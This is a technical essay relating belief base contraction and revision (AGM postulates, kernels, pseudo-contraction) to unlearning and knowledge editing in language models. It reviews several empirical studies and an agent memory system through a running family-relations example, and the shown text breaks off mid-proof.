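Suppose the agent has observed h and f, has derived c, and trusts f less than h. Contracting by c also removes f, leaving {h}. Contracting by f cancels the derivation of c, but c stays in memory without support. A variant of the method also deletes beliefs that have lost their last derivation, so it removes c too. If the agent had also read c on a school form, that observation would keep c in memory. The variant therefore gives the expected results for both bases, while the original method treats base 1 like base 2.

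Both versions are fast, running in time proportional to kr + n, where r is the number of rules, k is the largest number of premises in a rule, and n is the number of beliefs in memory. The original method also satisfies all the basic AGM postulates for contraction except Recovery.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the postulates apply to a logic tailored to the agent. The only inferences in that logic are applications of the agent's rules, and the agent draws all of them. Any limited reasoner of this kind, even one that stops early, counts as perfect if its logic is restricted to the rules it has already applied.

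Under the weak logic, revision by the Levi identity, which removes the negation of the new sentence and then adds the sentence, can also produce a contradiction. Suppose the agent believes h and ¬c, its only rule derives c from h and f, and it learns f. Classically, h and ¬c would then imply ¬f, so the agent would have to give up h or ¬c before adding f. But the agent cannot derive ¬f with its one rule, so it removes nothing. It then adds f, derives c, and believes both c and ¬c.

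Alechina and colleagues therefore let the agent add the new sentence first, apply its rules, and then contract by the less preferred sentence in each contradictory pair. This can remove the new sentence, which violates the Success postulate. Success holds again if the agent prefers newer information and no single sentence leads to a contradiction by itself.

The agent's speed comes from its simple language. It cannot store "Wyatt's father is Xavier or Carlos", and it cannot revise its rules.

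### Counting the steps

Let C_b(A) be the set of sentences that a model derives from A with at most b reasoning steps. A step applies one rule of inference to sentences that are in A or that the model has already derived. To see how this operator behaves, we can add two sentences and a rule to the family:

- m: Camila's mother is Rosa.
- g: Wyatt's grandmother is Rosa.
- The new rule: c and m together imply g.

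From {h, f, m}, it takes one step to derive c and another to derive g. A model with a budget of one step gets different results if it starts again from its own conclusions:

- C₁({h, f, m}) = {h, f, m, c}
- C₁(C₁({h, f, m})) = {h, f, m, c, g}

Iteration fails because it requires these two sets to be the same. For any larger budget, a longer chain of rules makes it fail too.

In classical logic, {h, f, m} and {h, f, m, c} imply the same sentences, and the two bases differ only in how they respond to later changes. With a limit of one step, they differ even before any such change, because only a model that has stored c can reach g. Writing down an intermediate result can therefore give a model new beliefs, even if the result already follows from its base in classical logic.

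Whether Monotony holds depends on what "derives" means. If C_b(A) contains everything the model could derive in b steps, Monotony holds, since extra premises do not invalidate a derivation. If it contains only what the model does derive, Monotony can fail, because added text can make the model miss a conclusion it would otherwise have reached.

The experiments of Wu, Jiang and Aragam with irrelevant context suggest that this happens. In one arithmetic problem, for instance, they put a sentence about tourists at an ancient castle before a question about visitors to Buckingham Palace. On such problems, the shifts in a model's answers predicted its errors better than the variation between its answers to the original question did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores were 0.917 and 0.861, so the shifts seem to be more than random variation. (Inclusion can fail too, if a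 model does not recall a fact it has stored.)

### Which theorems survive

Several theorems about belief change require the operator to be compact, which means that whatever follows from a set also follows from some finite part of it. C_b is compact because b steps can use only finitely many premises. The last column of the table concerns the ideal version of C_b, which contains everything the model could derive.

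| Theorem | Conditions on the operator | Does C_b meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| AGM's six postulates characterise partial meet contraction of a belief set | Inclusion, Monotony, Iteration, compactness, all classical consequences, reasoning by cases | No |
| The same, with Relevance instead of Recovery | Inclusion, Monotony, Iteration | No |
| Hansson's four postulates characterise partial meet contraction of a base | Monotony, compactness | Yes |
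| A similar theorem for revising a base | Monotony, compactness, non-contravention | Not always |
| A theorem for revision based on consistency | Monotony, compactness | Yes |

Wassermann and Hansson (1999) introduced the general theorem about contracting a base in *Local Change*, where they used it for a believer who consults only the relevant part of a base. The theorem does not need Iteration, so the four postulates still characterise partial meet contraction for a model with a fixed budget. This is an advantage of bases over belief sets, whose theorems do need Iteration.

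Non-contravention requires that if a base together with p implies ¬p, the base already implies ¬p without p. This holds in classical logic, which is why external revision never removes the new sentence, but it can fail for a limited reasoner. Suppose a school form says that all the school's forms are unreliable, and let p be "This form is reliable". The believer stores p → ¬p. Classically, this sentence alone implies ¬p, but a reasoner who can only apply conditionals to known premises must accept p before reaching ¬p. For this reasoner, {p, p → ¬p} is a kernel for ¬p, so external revision by p may delete p.

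In *Base Belief Change for finitary monotonic logics*, Pardo, Dellunde and Godo avoid the problem by keeping the largest parts of the base that are consistent with the new sentence, instead of the largest parts that do not imply its negation. Their definition of a logic includes Iteration, but their proof does not use it.

If added text can distract the model, Monotony fails and none of these theorems applies. The choice between remainders and kernels then matters more. Suppose a model derives c from {h, f} but not from {h, f, d}, where d is a distracting sentence, and a developer wants to contract {h, f, d} by c. The whole base does not yield c, so its only remainder is itself, and partial meet contraction leaves it unchanged. If someone later deletes d, the model will derive c.

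Kernel contraction avoids this problem. The set {h, f} is a kernel for c whether or not d is present, so the contraction removes h or f. Even without Monotony, any finite set that yields c contains a minimal subset that does so, so once every kernel has lost an element, no part of the remaining base can yield c. This is a good reason to prefer kernels for models that often miss a conclusion when given extra premises, although finding all the kernels may take a lot of computation.

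A fixed budget also weakens the Success guarantee. With a budget of one step, {h, f, m} does not yield g, so contracting by g changes nothing, and a user who lets the model take two steps will still get the name of Wyatt's grandmother. A small budget may accurately describe the model's immediate output, but it is a poor test of whether a belief has been removed.

### Pseudo-contraction

Ordinary base contraction can only delete sentences, so a believer who has stored h ∧ f as one sentence must also lose h when giving up f. Hansson therefore defined pseudo-contraction, which may add weaker sentences as long as they follow from the old base. In one of his examples, a speaker believes that Andy is the mayor's son and that Bob is too. The mayor then mentions having only one son. The speaker should stop believing that both are the mayor's sons, but can keep the belief that at least one of them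 is.

In *Partial meet pseudo-contractions*, David Santos, Bitencourt Matos and colleagues (2018) give a general method for removing a sentence p from a base using two consequence operators. A weak operator, Cn*, first adds some consequences to the base. Partial meet contraction then removes p from the enlarged base, using classical consequence, Cn, to decide which subsets imply p. This is ordinary base contraction if Cn* adds nothing, and AGM contraction of a belief set if Cn* is the same as Cn.

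Their method separates two uses of Cn, determining what the believer infers and testing whether a contraction has removed p. The believer may draw only a few inferences, but the contracted base must not imply p even for a perfect reasoner. A contraction that used the believer's weak operator for both purposes could leave a base from which someone who reasons further could derive p.

Suppose Cn* includes one use of the family rule. It then turns {h, f} into {h, f, c}, and contracting by f leaves {h, c}. The belief that Wyatt is Camila's child remains even though its only support has been removed, so the method treats base 1 like base 2.

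David Santos and colleagues see this kind of result as an advantage. They describe someone who believes that the town of Juazeiro do Norte is in the state of Pernambuco, and that Pernambuco is in Brazil. When a colleague says that the town is not in Pernambuco, the person can still believe that it is in Brazil. That seems sensible, because a mistake about the state is more likely than one about the country. Keeping the conclusion is less sensible in Wyatt's case, because once f is gone, nothing connects him with Camila.

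The method can also change the base when nothing needs to be removed. Contracting {h, f} by an unrelated sentence that the base does not imply gives {h, f, c}. The new base has the same classical consequences, but c is now a stored belief and will survive if the believer later gives up f.

Their characterisation theorem for the method requires Cn* to satisfy Inclusion and Iteration and to draw only valid inferences. C_b usually fails Iteration, so it does not qualify. The operator from the Juazeiro example also fails Iteration in general, because it links two conditionals at a time and needs a second application to connect the first sentence in a chain of three with the last.

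Another pseudo-contraction, by Bernhard Nebel, adds too much. To restore Recovery, it adds a conditional from the removed sentence to the conjunction of everything in the old base. If a believer with base 1 gives up c by dropping f, Nebel's method adds c → (h ∧ f), so the method is as awkward for unlearning as Recovery itself.

In *Postulates Here, Postulates Everywhere*, Rocha and Wassermann (2026) survey many attempts to avoid needless loss of beliefs and conclude that no single postulate captures minimal change for every logic and every way of representing beliefs.

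### When equivalent sentences have different effects

AGM's Extensionality postulate requires logically equivalent sentences to have the same effect. Logicians call a theory hyperintensional if it can treat such sentences differently. *Dynamic Hyperintensional Belief Revision* (2021) develops a hyperintensional logic for believers who do not know every truth of logic and whose beliefs are not closed under classical consequence.

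In 2019, Francesco Berto proposed a simple version that assigns a subject matter to every sentence. Someone who learns p comes to believe q only if q is true in the situations they consider most plausible given p, and q adds no subject matter that is absent from p. A person who learns that Shakespeare wrote Hamlet does not come to believe that Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it, because Dickens is a new subject.

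The restriction is too strong for the family example. Someone who already believes that Xavier is Camila's husband and then learns that he is Wyatt's father should be able to conclude that Wyatt is Camila's child. But the new sentence is not about Camila, so in Berto's simple version, learning it alone does not lead to that conclusion, though learning both sentences together can.

Subject matter also does not explain the reversal curse. "Xavier is Wyatt's father" and "Wyatt is Xavier's child" are equivalent if the logic includes the rule for reversing the relation and the fact that Xavier is a man. They also seem to have the same subject matter, so Berto's theory gives no reason for a model to learn one without the other. C_b does give a reason, because getting from one sentence to the other takes at least one extra step, and a model that can't take that step has only the sentence it was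 taught.

A small reasoning budget can make contraction hyperintensional, so that it treats logically equivalent sentences differently, without any theory of subject matter. If a model can derive p within its budget but not an equivalent sentence q, only contracting by p removes anything. *Belief Contraction in Non-classical logics as Hyperintensional Belief Change* (Souza and Wassermann, 2021) connects contraction in weak logics to hyperintensional change more generally.

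These theories are more useful to an editor as descriptions than as standards. A developer who changes a model's answer about who Wyatt's father is wants the change to hold in every equivalent wording. If the model treats two equivalent edits differently, a hyperintensional theory can describe that behaviour, but the developer still wants the model to satisfy Extensionality.

### Does the family rule belong in the base or in the operator?

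So far, the family rule has mostly been part of Cn, where no change of belief can alter it. This is a problem because the rule fails for stepchildren. Suppose Wyatt is Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. Then h and f are true and c is false, but a believer whose operator includes the rule cannot consistently accept h, f and ¬c. If they learn ¬c, they must give up a true belief about Xavier.

If the rule is in the base instead, the base is {h, f, r}, where r is h ∧ f → c. Its only kernel for c contains all three sentences, so the believer can give up r, keep both facts, and add ¬c without contradiction.

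The believer still has to choose r over h and f, and the usual advice is to do the opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gärdenfors held that people should generally keep natural laws rather than single facts, because laws explain more. But everyday generalisations have exceptions. In Wassermann's example, a traveller arrives in Toulouse in summer and finds it cold and wet. She would give up the belief that summers in the south of France are warm before the belief that Toulouse is in the south.

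Lorini and Schwarzentruber allow several degrees of protection for a rule: it can be an ordinary belief, a core belief that the agent never gives up, or a constraint that all agents share. Suppose the family rule is a shared constraint, h and f are ordinary beliefs, and the agent learns ¬c. Their revision keeps only the old beliefs that belong to every largest consistent subset, so it removes both h and f. If h and f are core beliefs, the agent rejects ¬c, although ¬c is true. Making the rule an ordinary belief is not enough, since the same revision would then remove h, f and the rule. The agent must also prefer h and f to the rule, and Lorini and Schwarzentruber note that revision could select among the subsets instead of using them all.

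The sentence r concerns only one family. If the base instead contains the rule for all families as a single sentence, one stepchild refutes it. Ordinary base contraction then deletes the whole rule, and the believer can no longer use it to work out anyone's children. It is more sensible to add an exception for children from earlier relationships. Ordinary base contraction can't do this because it never adds a sentence, but the weakened rule follows from the old one, so pseudo-contraction can add it if Cn* produces it.

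Moving a rule to the base also has a drawback. A developer who wants a model to stop implying c could satisfy Success by deleting r and keeping h and f, but anyone who knows how families usually work could still infer c from the model's answers.

Not every rule can move from the operator to the base. A reasoner needs some rule for applying the conditionals it has stored, and storing that rule as another conditional would only create the need for a further rule to apply it, as Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895. It is reasonable to keep the rules of logic in the operator, along with rules that hold by definition, such as the rule that if X is Y's father, then Y is X's child. Generalisations that a new fact could refute belong in the base.

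Current knowledge edits do not settle whether the family rule, that a husband's children are also his wife's, belongs in the base or in the consequence operator. Each edit changes a triple of subject, relation and object, and no such triple can express the rule. A developer who uses the rule to check an edited model has in effect put it in the operator. The check would then report a contradiction if the model correctly answered that Xavier is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, and that Wyatt is not Camila's child.

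## When has a fact been removed?

Suppose a developer wants a language model to forget that Wyatt is Camila's child (c). The simplest check, the statement test, is to ask the model who Camila's child is. The model passes if it no longer answers "Wyatt". The inference test also requires that c no longer follow from anything else the model states. A model that no longer states c, but still answers that Camila's husband is Xavier (h) and that Wyatt's father is Xavier (f), passes only the statement test.

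Hansson's Success postulate is the inference test. It requires p ∉ Cn(B ÷ p) unless p is a logical truth, whereas the statement test requires only p ∉ B ÷ p. Base 1, {h, f}, passes the statement test for c before anyone removes anything, because c was never in the base. The two tests always agree on a belief set, because a belief set contains everything it implies.

### Deep unlearning

Most early work on unlearning used the statement test. In 2024, Wu and colleagues used the inference test to define deep unlearning. They describe what a model knows as a set K of facts and a set R of rules, and write Ω(K, R) for everything the rules can derive from K. A method that removes the facts U has deeply unlearned a target k if k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R). With Ω as the consequence operator, this condition is the Success postulate.

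A developer also wants to keep as much as possible, so the ideal is to remove one of Wu and colleagues' minimal sets, where putting back any fact would let the target follow again. Deleting such a set leaves a remainder, and the facts missing from any remainder form such a set. A perfect unlearning method would therefore carry out a partial meet contraction that selects a single remainder.

To see how close real methods come, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on their 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts. They then tried four methods of erasing 55 of the relationships, one at a time. The 48 rules make this difficult because erasing one relationship can require erasing more than ten facts. For example, the data can state both that Wyatt's father is Xavier and that Xavier's child is Wyatt, and the first implies the second.

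Each attempt received two scores: recall, the share of the best-matching minimal set that the method removed, and accuracy, the share of all other facts that the model kept. No method reached 0.8 on both. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely, came closest. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, its recall was 0.75 when accuracy had to be at least 0.8, and its accuracy was 0.77 when recall had to be at least 0.8. Gradient ascent passed the statement test without much loss of accuracy.

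A recall of 0.8 is also a weaker requirement than Success. If a method has deeply unlearned k, the facts it left behind lie inside some remainder, so the facts it removed include a whole minimal set and its recall is 1. Any recall below 1 therefore means that the target still follows from the facts left behind, though measured recall may be somewhat too low because Wu and colleagues could not list every minimal set. If the average recall is 0.75, Success could hold for up to three quarters of the targets, or for none of them.

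Accuracy measures needless loss. An accuracy of 0.8 means losing nearly 140 of the 700 facts to erase one. Some of that loss cannot be justified. The rules derive family relationships only from other family relationships, so a person's job or birthplace never helps to imply who their child is, and removing either violates Core-retainment. At a recall of 0.8, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts on the two Llama models, but only about 60% of the family relationships.

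These models are now old and small, and the three better methods did best on the larger ones. The results are more useful for showing that passing the statement test does little to predict passing the inference test.

### Evidence that falls short of proof

The family rules have no exceptions, but many real facts support one another more loosely. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tried five methods of erasing 200 facts that each of two open models knew. The facts came from a public database built largely on Wikipedia. For each target fact, they collected the related facts that the model still accepted afterwards, in chains of up to three steps. A stronger model, o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how confidently one could infer the target from these related facts. Counting this support usually lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20%, and by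 over 30% in more than half of the settings.

One fact targeted for unlearning was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model no longer had high confidence in this fact, but it still accepted that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. These two facts don't imply the target, since an architect can be known for other work for the same client. Success therefore holds under classical logic, but anyone who sees both facts can still make a good guess that the firm created Brookfield Place.

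Wei and colleagues therefore define removal relative to a judge. Let G be all the facts the model still accepts, and let f(G, e) be the judge's score for how well G supports the target fact e. Unlearning succeeds to degree γ if f(G, e) ≤ γ. Removal is thus a matter of degree, and a developer must decide how much support to tolerate. G includes facts the model holds with low confidence. When Wei and colleagues ignored these, unlearning looked more effective than it was.

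The judge stands in for anyone who might question the model, so it should be at least as good at inference as that person. Wei and colleagues checked their judge, o4-mini, by comparing its ratings on 50 targets with those of three PhD students, and found a strong correlation. Where o4-mini gave the higher rating, there were often 50 to 100 supporting facts, and the students had probably missed some of the connections.

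Methods that preserved neighbouring facts generally also preserved most of the support for the target. One exception was negative preference optimisation, a milder variant of gradient ascent. In one setting, it left 94% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged and reduced the judge's ratings by 59% on average.

A questioner may also use facts they already know. Suppose a developer contracts base 1 by c and keeps f. Anyone who knows that Xavier is Camila's husband can ask the model who Wyatt's father is and infer c. To prevent this, the developer must ensure that c doesn't follow from what the model states together with h. In classical logic, a set together with h implies c exactly when the set alone implies h → c. The developer should therefore contract by h → c instead of c. With the family rule in Cn, f implies h → c, so the contraction must remove f.

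The same reasoning shows when removal is impossible. Let A be the conjunction of everything the questioner already knows. If A implies c, then A → c is a logical truth, and no contraction can remove it. Wei and colleagues mention a model that forgets that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. A developer could erase those two facts as well, but a person who already knows them can infer that Mount Fuji is a volcano without the model.

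### Cutting every path

The studies so far measure how much support an unlearning method leaves behind. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, look for the support first and then decide which parts of it to erase. Their method takes three steps:

1. Search the model for supporting paths, which are chains of facts that lead from the target's subject to its object.
2. Discard the paths that do not really support the target, and those with facts that the model doesn't hold with enough confidence.
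3. Choose a set of facts that includes at least one from every remaining path, and erase it along with the target.

For example, the model may have to forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. One way to infer this is from the facts that Arthur Weasley is Ron's father and that Ginny is Arthur's daughter. Together, these two facts act as a kernel, because removing either one blocks the inference.

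The third step acts as an incision function. Many sets of facts would break every path, so Wang and colleagues choose the one with the lowest total weight, where each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it. Graph theory calls this a minimum cut. It removes the facts that the model is least sure of, much as a believer in AGM theory gives up the beliefs they would least mind losing. A minimum cut contains no unnecessary facts, since leaving one out would lower the total weight. If the paths were exactly the kernels, deleting the cut and the target would leave a remainder.

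Treating kernels as paths in a graph makes the choice much easier to compute. Finding the lowest-weight set of statements that breaks every kernel is NP-hard in general, but fast algorithms can find a minimum cut without listing the paths. The party with thirty guests has more than a billion kernels, but its graph is only a chain of thirty links, each with two parallel connections, one for each statement about a guest. If all the statements have the same weight, a minimum cut removes both statements about any one guest.

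Wang and colleagues tested the method on facts from the Harry Potter novels, using two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. They chose the 100 targets with the most supporting paths and compared three lists of facts to erase. The first list had only the targets. The second added the minimum cut, bringing the total to 236 facts on Qwen and 232 on Gemma. The third added all the support the search had found, bringing the totals to 616 and 639 respectively.

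Their effectiveness score for a path is 1 if the unlearned model gets any fact in the path wrong. Otherwise, it is the proportion by which the model's confidence in the path's weakest fact has fallen. The table shows the results for gradient ascent, one of five methods they tried. "Nearby" is the share of answers about neighbouring facts that stayed the same, and "reasoning" is accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

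| Facts erased | Qwen: effectiveness | Qwen: nearby | Qwen: reasoning | Gemma: effectiveness | Gemma: nearby | Gemma: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 1 | 0.814 |
| Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |
| Targets and all support | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

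Erasing the minimum cut along with the targets made all five methods more effective on both models than erasing the targets alone. The scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.94 on Qwen and from 0.49 to 0.70 on Gemma. The additional training examples do not fully explain the gain. When Wang and colleagues lengthened the targets-only list for Qwen to 236 examples, the minimum cut still scored between 0.03 and 0.17 higher, though it changed more of the nearby answers.

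The cut's advantage over erasing all support in preserving nearby answers depends on the method. With gradient ascent on Qwen, the advantage was small. With a version of negative preference optimisation that also trains the model on facts to keep, Qwen kept 89% of its nearby answers after the cut and 61% after the erasure of all support. Effectiveness was 0.883 for the cut and 0.947 for the erasure.

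Gemma got a perfect score because the training broke the model. After gradient ascent on all the support, none of its nearby answers stayed the same and it solved none of the reasoning tasks. A model that gets every question wrong has no supporting paths left, so it passes the inference test trivially, just as a believer who gives up every belief satisfies Success. Gemma still scored 0.738, down from 0.760, on a general knowledge test that ranks ready-made answers by the probability the model assigns them. The training may have damaged the model's ability to give answers more than its knowledge.

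The effectiveness score, like recall, is an average, so a score of 0.926 does not show how many of the 100 targets have lost all their support. A single unbroken path is enough to infer a target.

### Where paths and kernels differ

Supporting paths closely match kernels for family relationships, but some kernels are not paths. Suppose a model knows that Camila was born in 1960 and that Wyatt was born in the year she turned 30. Together these facts imply that Wyatt was born in 1990. Neither fact mentions 1990, so no chain of facts leads from Wyatt to that year, and a search for paths would miss this kernel.

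A kernel can also contain a fact that lies off the path. If the family rule allows for stepchildren, deriving c requires h, f and the belief that Xavier has had children only with Camila. The path from Camila to Wyatt contains only h and f. Cutting either of them still breaks the kernel, but the third belief might have been the easiest to give up, and the minimum cut cannot select it because it is not on the path.

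The cut can also remove too much. Wang and colleagues join the accepted paths into one graph, where pieces of different paths may form new routes that nobody has checked. The cut has to break those routes too, even if the facts along them do not support the target, so it may delete facts that should be kept under Relevance.

The model-based search also misses paths. It found 1,376 that passed the checks on Gemma and 2,618 on Qwen, while searching a graph that Wang and colleagues had extracted from the novels gave 2,794 and 3,197. For 7% of the targets on Gemma and 4% on Qwen, the model-based search found no support, so there was nothing to cut. Wang and colleagues also looked for names that appeared in the models' internal activations but not in their written answers, which raised the number of accepted paths on Gemma from 828 to 1,376.

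Missed paths may be one reason the method is less effective with more targets. On Qwen, its average effectiveness was 0.99 for the 50 targets with the most paths, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200.

Contracting a belief base removes exactly the chosen sentences. However precisely Wang and colleagues choose the facts to erase from a language model, the training that follows may leave some of them in place and damage others. When they trained only a small addition to the weights, erasing the targets alone gave three of the five methods a negative score, meaning that Qwen had become more confident in the supporting facts overall. With the minimum cut, the scores ranged from −0.05 to 0.79.

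### An agent memory that deletes only what it states

Deletion is exact in an external memory, so Success may be easier to achieve there. *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes a memory system called Kumiho and explicitly treats it as a belief base. Kumiho stores each change as a new revision, never overwriting an entry, and marks the current revisions with movable tags. The belief base is the content of all the tagged revisions.

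To contract by a sentence A, Kumiho finds every tagged revision that contains A, removes its tags, and hides the item from the agent's searches. The old revision stays in the database, where a human operator can still find it.

This passes the statement test. Park acknowledges that if one revision contains B and another contains B → A, contracting by A leaves both in place, because neither contains A itself. He calls this a deliberate choice that avoids computing consequences. If Kumiho stored h, f and the family rule as separate entries alongside c, contracting by c would delete only c. An agent that later retrieved the other entries could easily infer c again. In Greenblatt's tests, strong language models combined facts almost without error when the facts were in the prompt.

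The Success postulate that Park lists as proved is the one for revision, which requires only that the new sentence be in the base. For contraction, he could reply that Kumiho mostly stores simple statements, none of which implies another. In a logic without rules such as the family rule, A follows from a set of simple statements only if A is one of them, so deleting A is enough. Success for contraction then holds for the same reason as in Alechina and colleagues' rule-based agent, because the logic has none of the inferences that contraction would have to block.

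Even the statement test depends on wording. The agent turns each belief into a structured entry and may record the same belief twice in different words, so a contraction could remove one version and leave the other. Park notes that his proofs apply only after the agent has created these entries.

Park also claims that Kumiho satisfies Relevance and Core-retainment, which allow a belief to be removed only if restoring it could help to restore the target. Both proofs fail when a revision holds more than one belief. Suppose a revision contains f and "Wyatt was born in Lyon". Contracting by f also removes the birthplace, although restoring the birthplace can't help to imply who Wyatt's father is. In the proof of Relevance, Park concedes that restoring such a belief does not restore the target, but argues that the postulate still holds because the belief was lost only through sharing a revision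 with the target. However, Relevance requires a logical connection, which sharing a revision does not provide.

The proof of Core-retainment contains the same concession and fails in the same way. Park's versions of the two postulates are the same condition, because his Relevance omits the requirement that the set B′ contain everything that survived the contraction. He also reports testing the postulates in 49 scenarios, but a counterexample refutes a general claim however many examples satisfy it. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) nonetheless cites Kumiho as showing that these guarantees are feasible in an agent's memory.

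Storing one belief per item, which Park mentions as an option, would repair both proofs for simple statements but undercut his argument against Recovery, the requirement that removing a sentence and adding it back restores every earlier belief. Park rejects Recovery on principle and gives the example of a revision that contains A, B and C. Contracting by A removes all three, and adding A back restores only A. But unless B and C depended on A, the believer should never have lost them. With one belief per item, removing a simple statement and adding it back would restore the base exactly. Hansson also rejected Recovery, but because it can restore beliefs the believer no longer has grounds for.

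Kumiho already records much of what a better contraction would need. Its entries can carry links to the evidence they came from and to the entries they depend on. When a premise changes, Kumiho can follow these links to list the conclusions that may need review. Contraction has to go the other way, from a conclusion back to its premises. If c had links to h and f, Kumiho could follow them to identify h and f as the candidates to give up. But its contraction doesn't use the links, and the links would not reveal an inference that nobody had recorded.

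### Do removed facts come back?

Hiding an entry in Kumiho leaves it in the database, and unlearning may likewise leave a fact in a model's weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposes a stricter standard than either test so far. It applies to facts that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method has removed such a fact only if the resulting weights would have been the same, apart from chance, had the other answer been true. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

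A model that meets this standard also passes the other two tests, because if it still stated facts that implied the answer, its weights would carry information about the answer. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the standard may be stricter than safety requires, since making a fact very hard to recover can be enough. Nobody can check directly whether a model meets the standard, so Deeb and Roger looked for signs of failure. They retrained an unlearned model on some of the removed facts and tested it on others that those facts gave no help in guessing.

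Most of the other facts came back. For knowledge from a model's original training, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods tested, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The retraining does not seem to have taught the model the missing answers. On multiple-choice questions about a set of invented birthdays, a model that had never seen any of them reached only 31.2% after the same retraining.

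The results were different for facts that the model had learned in a later round of fine-tuning. When Deeb and Roger taught the model the invented birthdays and then removed them, two of the methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, while the third again allowed most of the facts to return. They warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is. Wu and colleagues also used fine-tuned facts in their family data, so even their poor scores may overstate how well the methods work.

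Recovery requires that beliefs lost as a side effect of giving up p return when p does. This result looks similar, but the facts that came back in Deeb and Roger's experiment had themselves been targets of the unlearning. Suppose a base contains two unrelated beliefs, p and q, and a developer removes both. Adding p back gives {p}, so the theory of belief bases predicts that q will not return. A belief set can lose p and q but keep p → q, in which case adding p back restores q. On this point the unlearned models behaved more like belief sets than like bases.

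A simpler explanation is that the facts never left the weights. Unlearning may mostly teach a model not to produce a certain group of answers, and retraining on some of them may undo this for the whole group. Deeb and Roger draw this conclusion, and their choice of facts supports it because the facts have little connection to one another. Surviving conditionals between such facts would be hard to explain, but suppression would affect the whole group whether or not its members were related.

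*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's activations before and after unlearning, on the same inputs in five languages. The activations stayed very similar through the first two thirds of the layers, with a somewhat larger change for Chinese, and diverged sharply only towards the end. This, too, suggests that unlearning changed how the model turned its knowledge into an answer and left most of that knowledge intact. But similar activations do not prove that a particular fact is still in the model.

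How the result bears on belief bases depends on what counts as a stored belief. If a model's base consists of the facts it states, a contraction took place, and the later return of q contradicts the theory. But if the base consists of the facts in the weights, there was no contraction, because Success was never satisfied. The second reading fits the evidence better, and it also casts doubt on the minimum-cut results. Wang and colleagues' effectiveness score relies on the model's answers, so it can't show whether a path has lost a fact or the model has merely stopped stating it.

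Whether Recovery holds for language models is an open empirical question. The family example shows how it could be tested. Suppose a developer makes a model forget c by removing f, and the model later learns c again from another source. If it then names Xavier as Wyatt's father more often than a comparable model that never knew f, Recovery holds in this case. The comparison is necessary because a model that never knew f might still guess Xavier, since he is Camila's husband.

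## When has a new fact been adopted?

Suppose a developer edits a language model so that Wyatt's father is Carlos instead of Xavier. The model also knows that Carlos's wife is Elena, so by the family rule Elena's child is Wyatt. Such an edit can succeed in three respects:

- Recall: the model answers "Carlos" when someone asks who Wyatt's father is.
- Stability: it gives the same answer in other wordings and keeps to it under challenge.
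- Use: it relies on the new fact elsewhere, for example by answering "Wyatt" when someone asks who Elena's child is.

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) scores edited models in a similar way, with separate scores for the original question, rephrased questions and multi-hop questions.

### What counts as a failed edit

In AGM, Success requires the revised belief set to contain the new sentence, and Closure requires it to contain everything that follows from its members. A model that names Carlos but can't name Elena's child has therefore not completed the revision. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) similarly considers an edit truly successful only if the model also gives correct new answers to questions that the edit affects.

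Expanding a belief base adds one sentence and leaves its consequences to be inferred. To replace Xavier with Carlos, a revision must also remove whatever conflicts with the new sentence, but it does not have to add the sentence about Elena. On this view, an edit fails if the model has not stored the new sentence or still holds something that contradicts it. If a consequence is missing, the model may only have failed to infer it.

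That excuse is weaker if a model readily draws a certain kind of inference from facts it learned in training but not from an edited fact, because the edit has then probably not stored the fact in a form the model can use. A test based on the base view should therefore compare the model's inferences from edited and unedited facts, whereas a test based on AGM compares the edited model with a perfect reasoner.

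Both views offer little guidance on challenges. Extensionality and Closure cover equivalent wordings, but none of AGM's six postulates requires a new belief to last. Success even works against this, because a believer who next receives the report ¬p must accept ¬p. Whether the believer should yield depends on what evidence the challenge adds. "Are you sure?" is weak evidence, but a scanned birth certificate may be a good reason to change the answer back.

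### Why a perfect reasoner keeps the new sentence

External revision adds a sentence p to the base and then contracts by ¬p. With classical consequence, it never removes a consistent p, whatever the base.

1. Suppose that p belongs to a kernel X for ¬p in B ∪ {p}, and let Y be X without p.
2. Since X is a kernel for ¬p, Y and p together imply ¬p.
3. In classical logic, if Y and p together imply a sentence r, then Y alone implies p → r. So Y implies p → ¬p.
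4. The sentence p → ¬p is equivalent to ¬p, so Y alone implies ¬p.
5. But Y is smaller than X, and no smaller part of a kernel for ¬p can imply ¬p. The supposition in step 1 is therefore false.

An incision function removes only members of kernels, so p stays. Since p is consistent, ¬p is not a logical truth, and every kernel therefore has at least one member that the incision can remove. The result then does not imply ¬p, so it is consistent.

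The same reasoning applies to partial meet contraction. If a set lacks p and does not imply ¬p, adding p to it will not make it imply ¬p, so every remainder contains p. The proof does not require the old base to be consistent.

Step 3 fails for a reasoner that can only apply rules to facts it has stored. Suppose an agent checks the fathers in its records with this rule: from "Wyatt's father is Carlos" and "Carlos is younger than Wyatt", infer "Wyatt's father is not Carlos".

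- p: Wyatt's father is Carlos.
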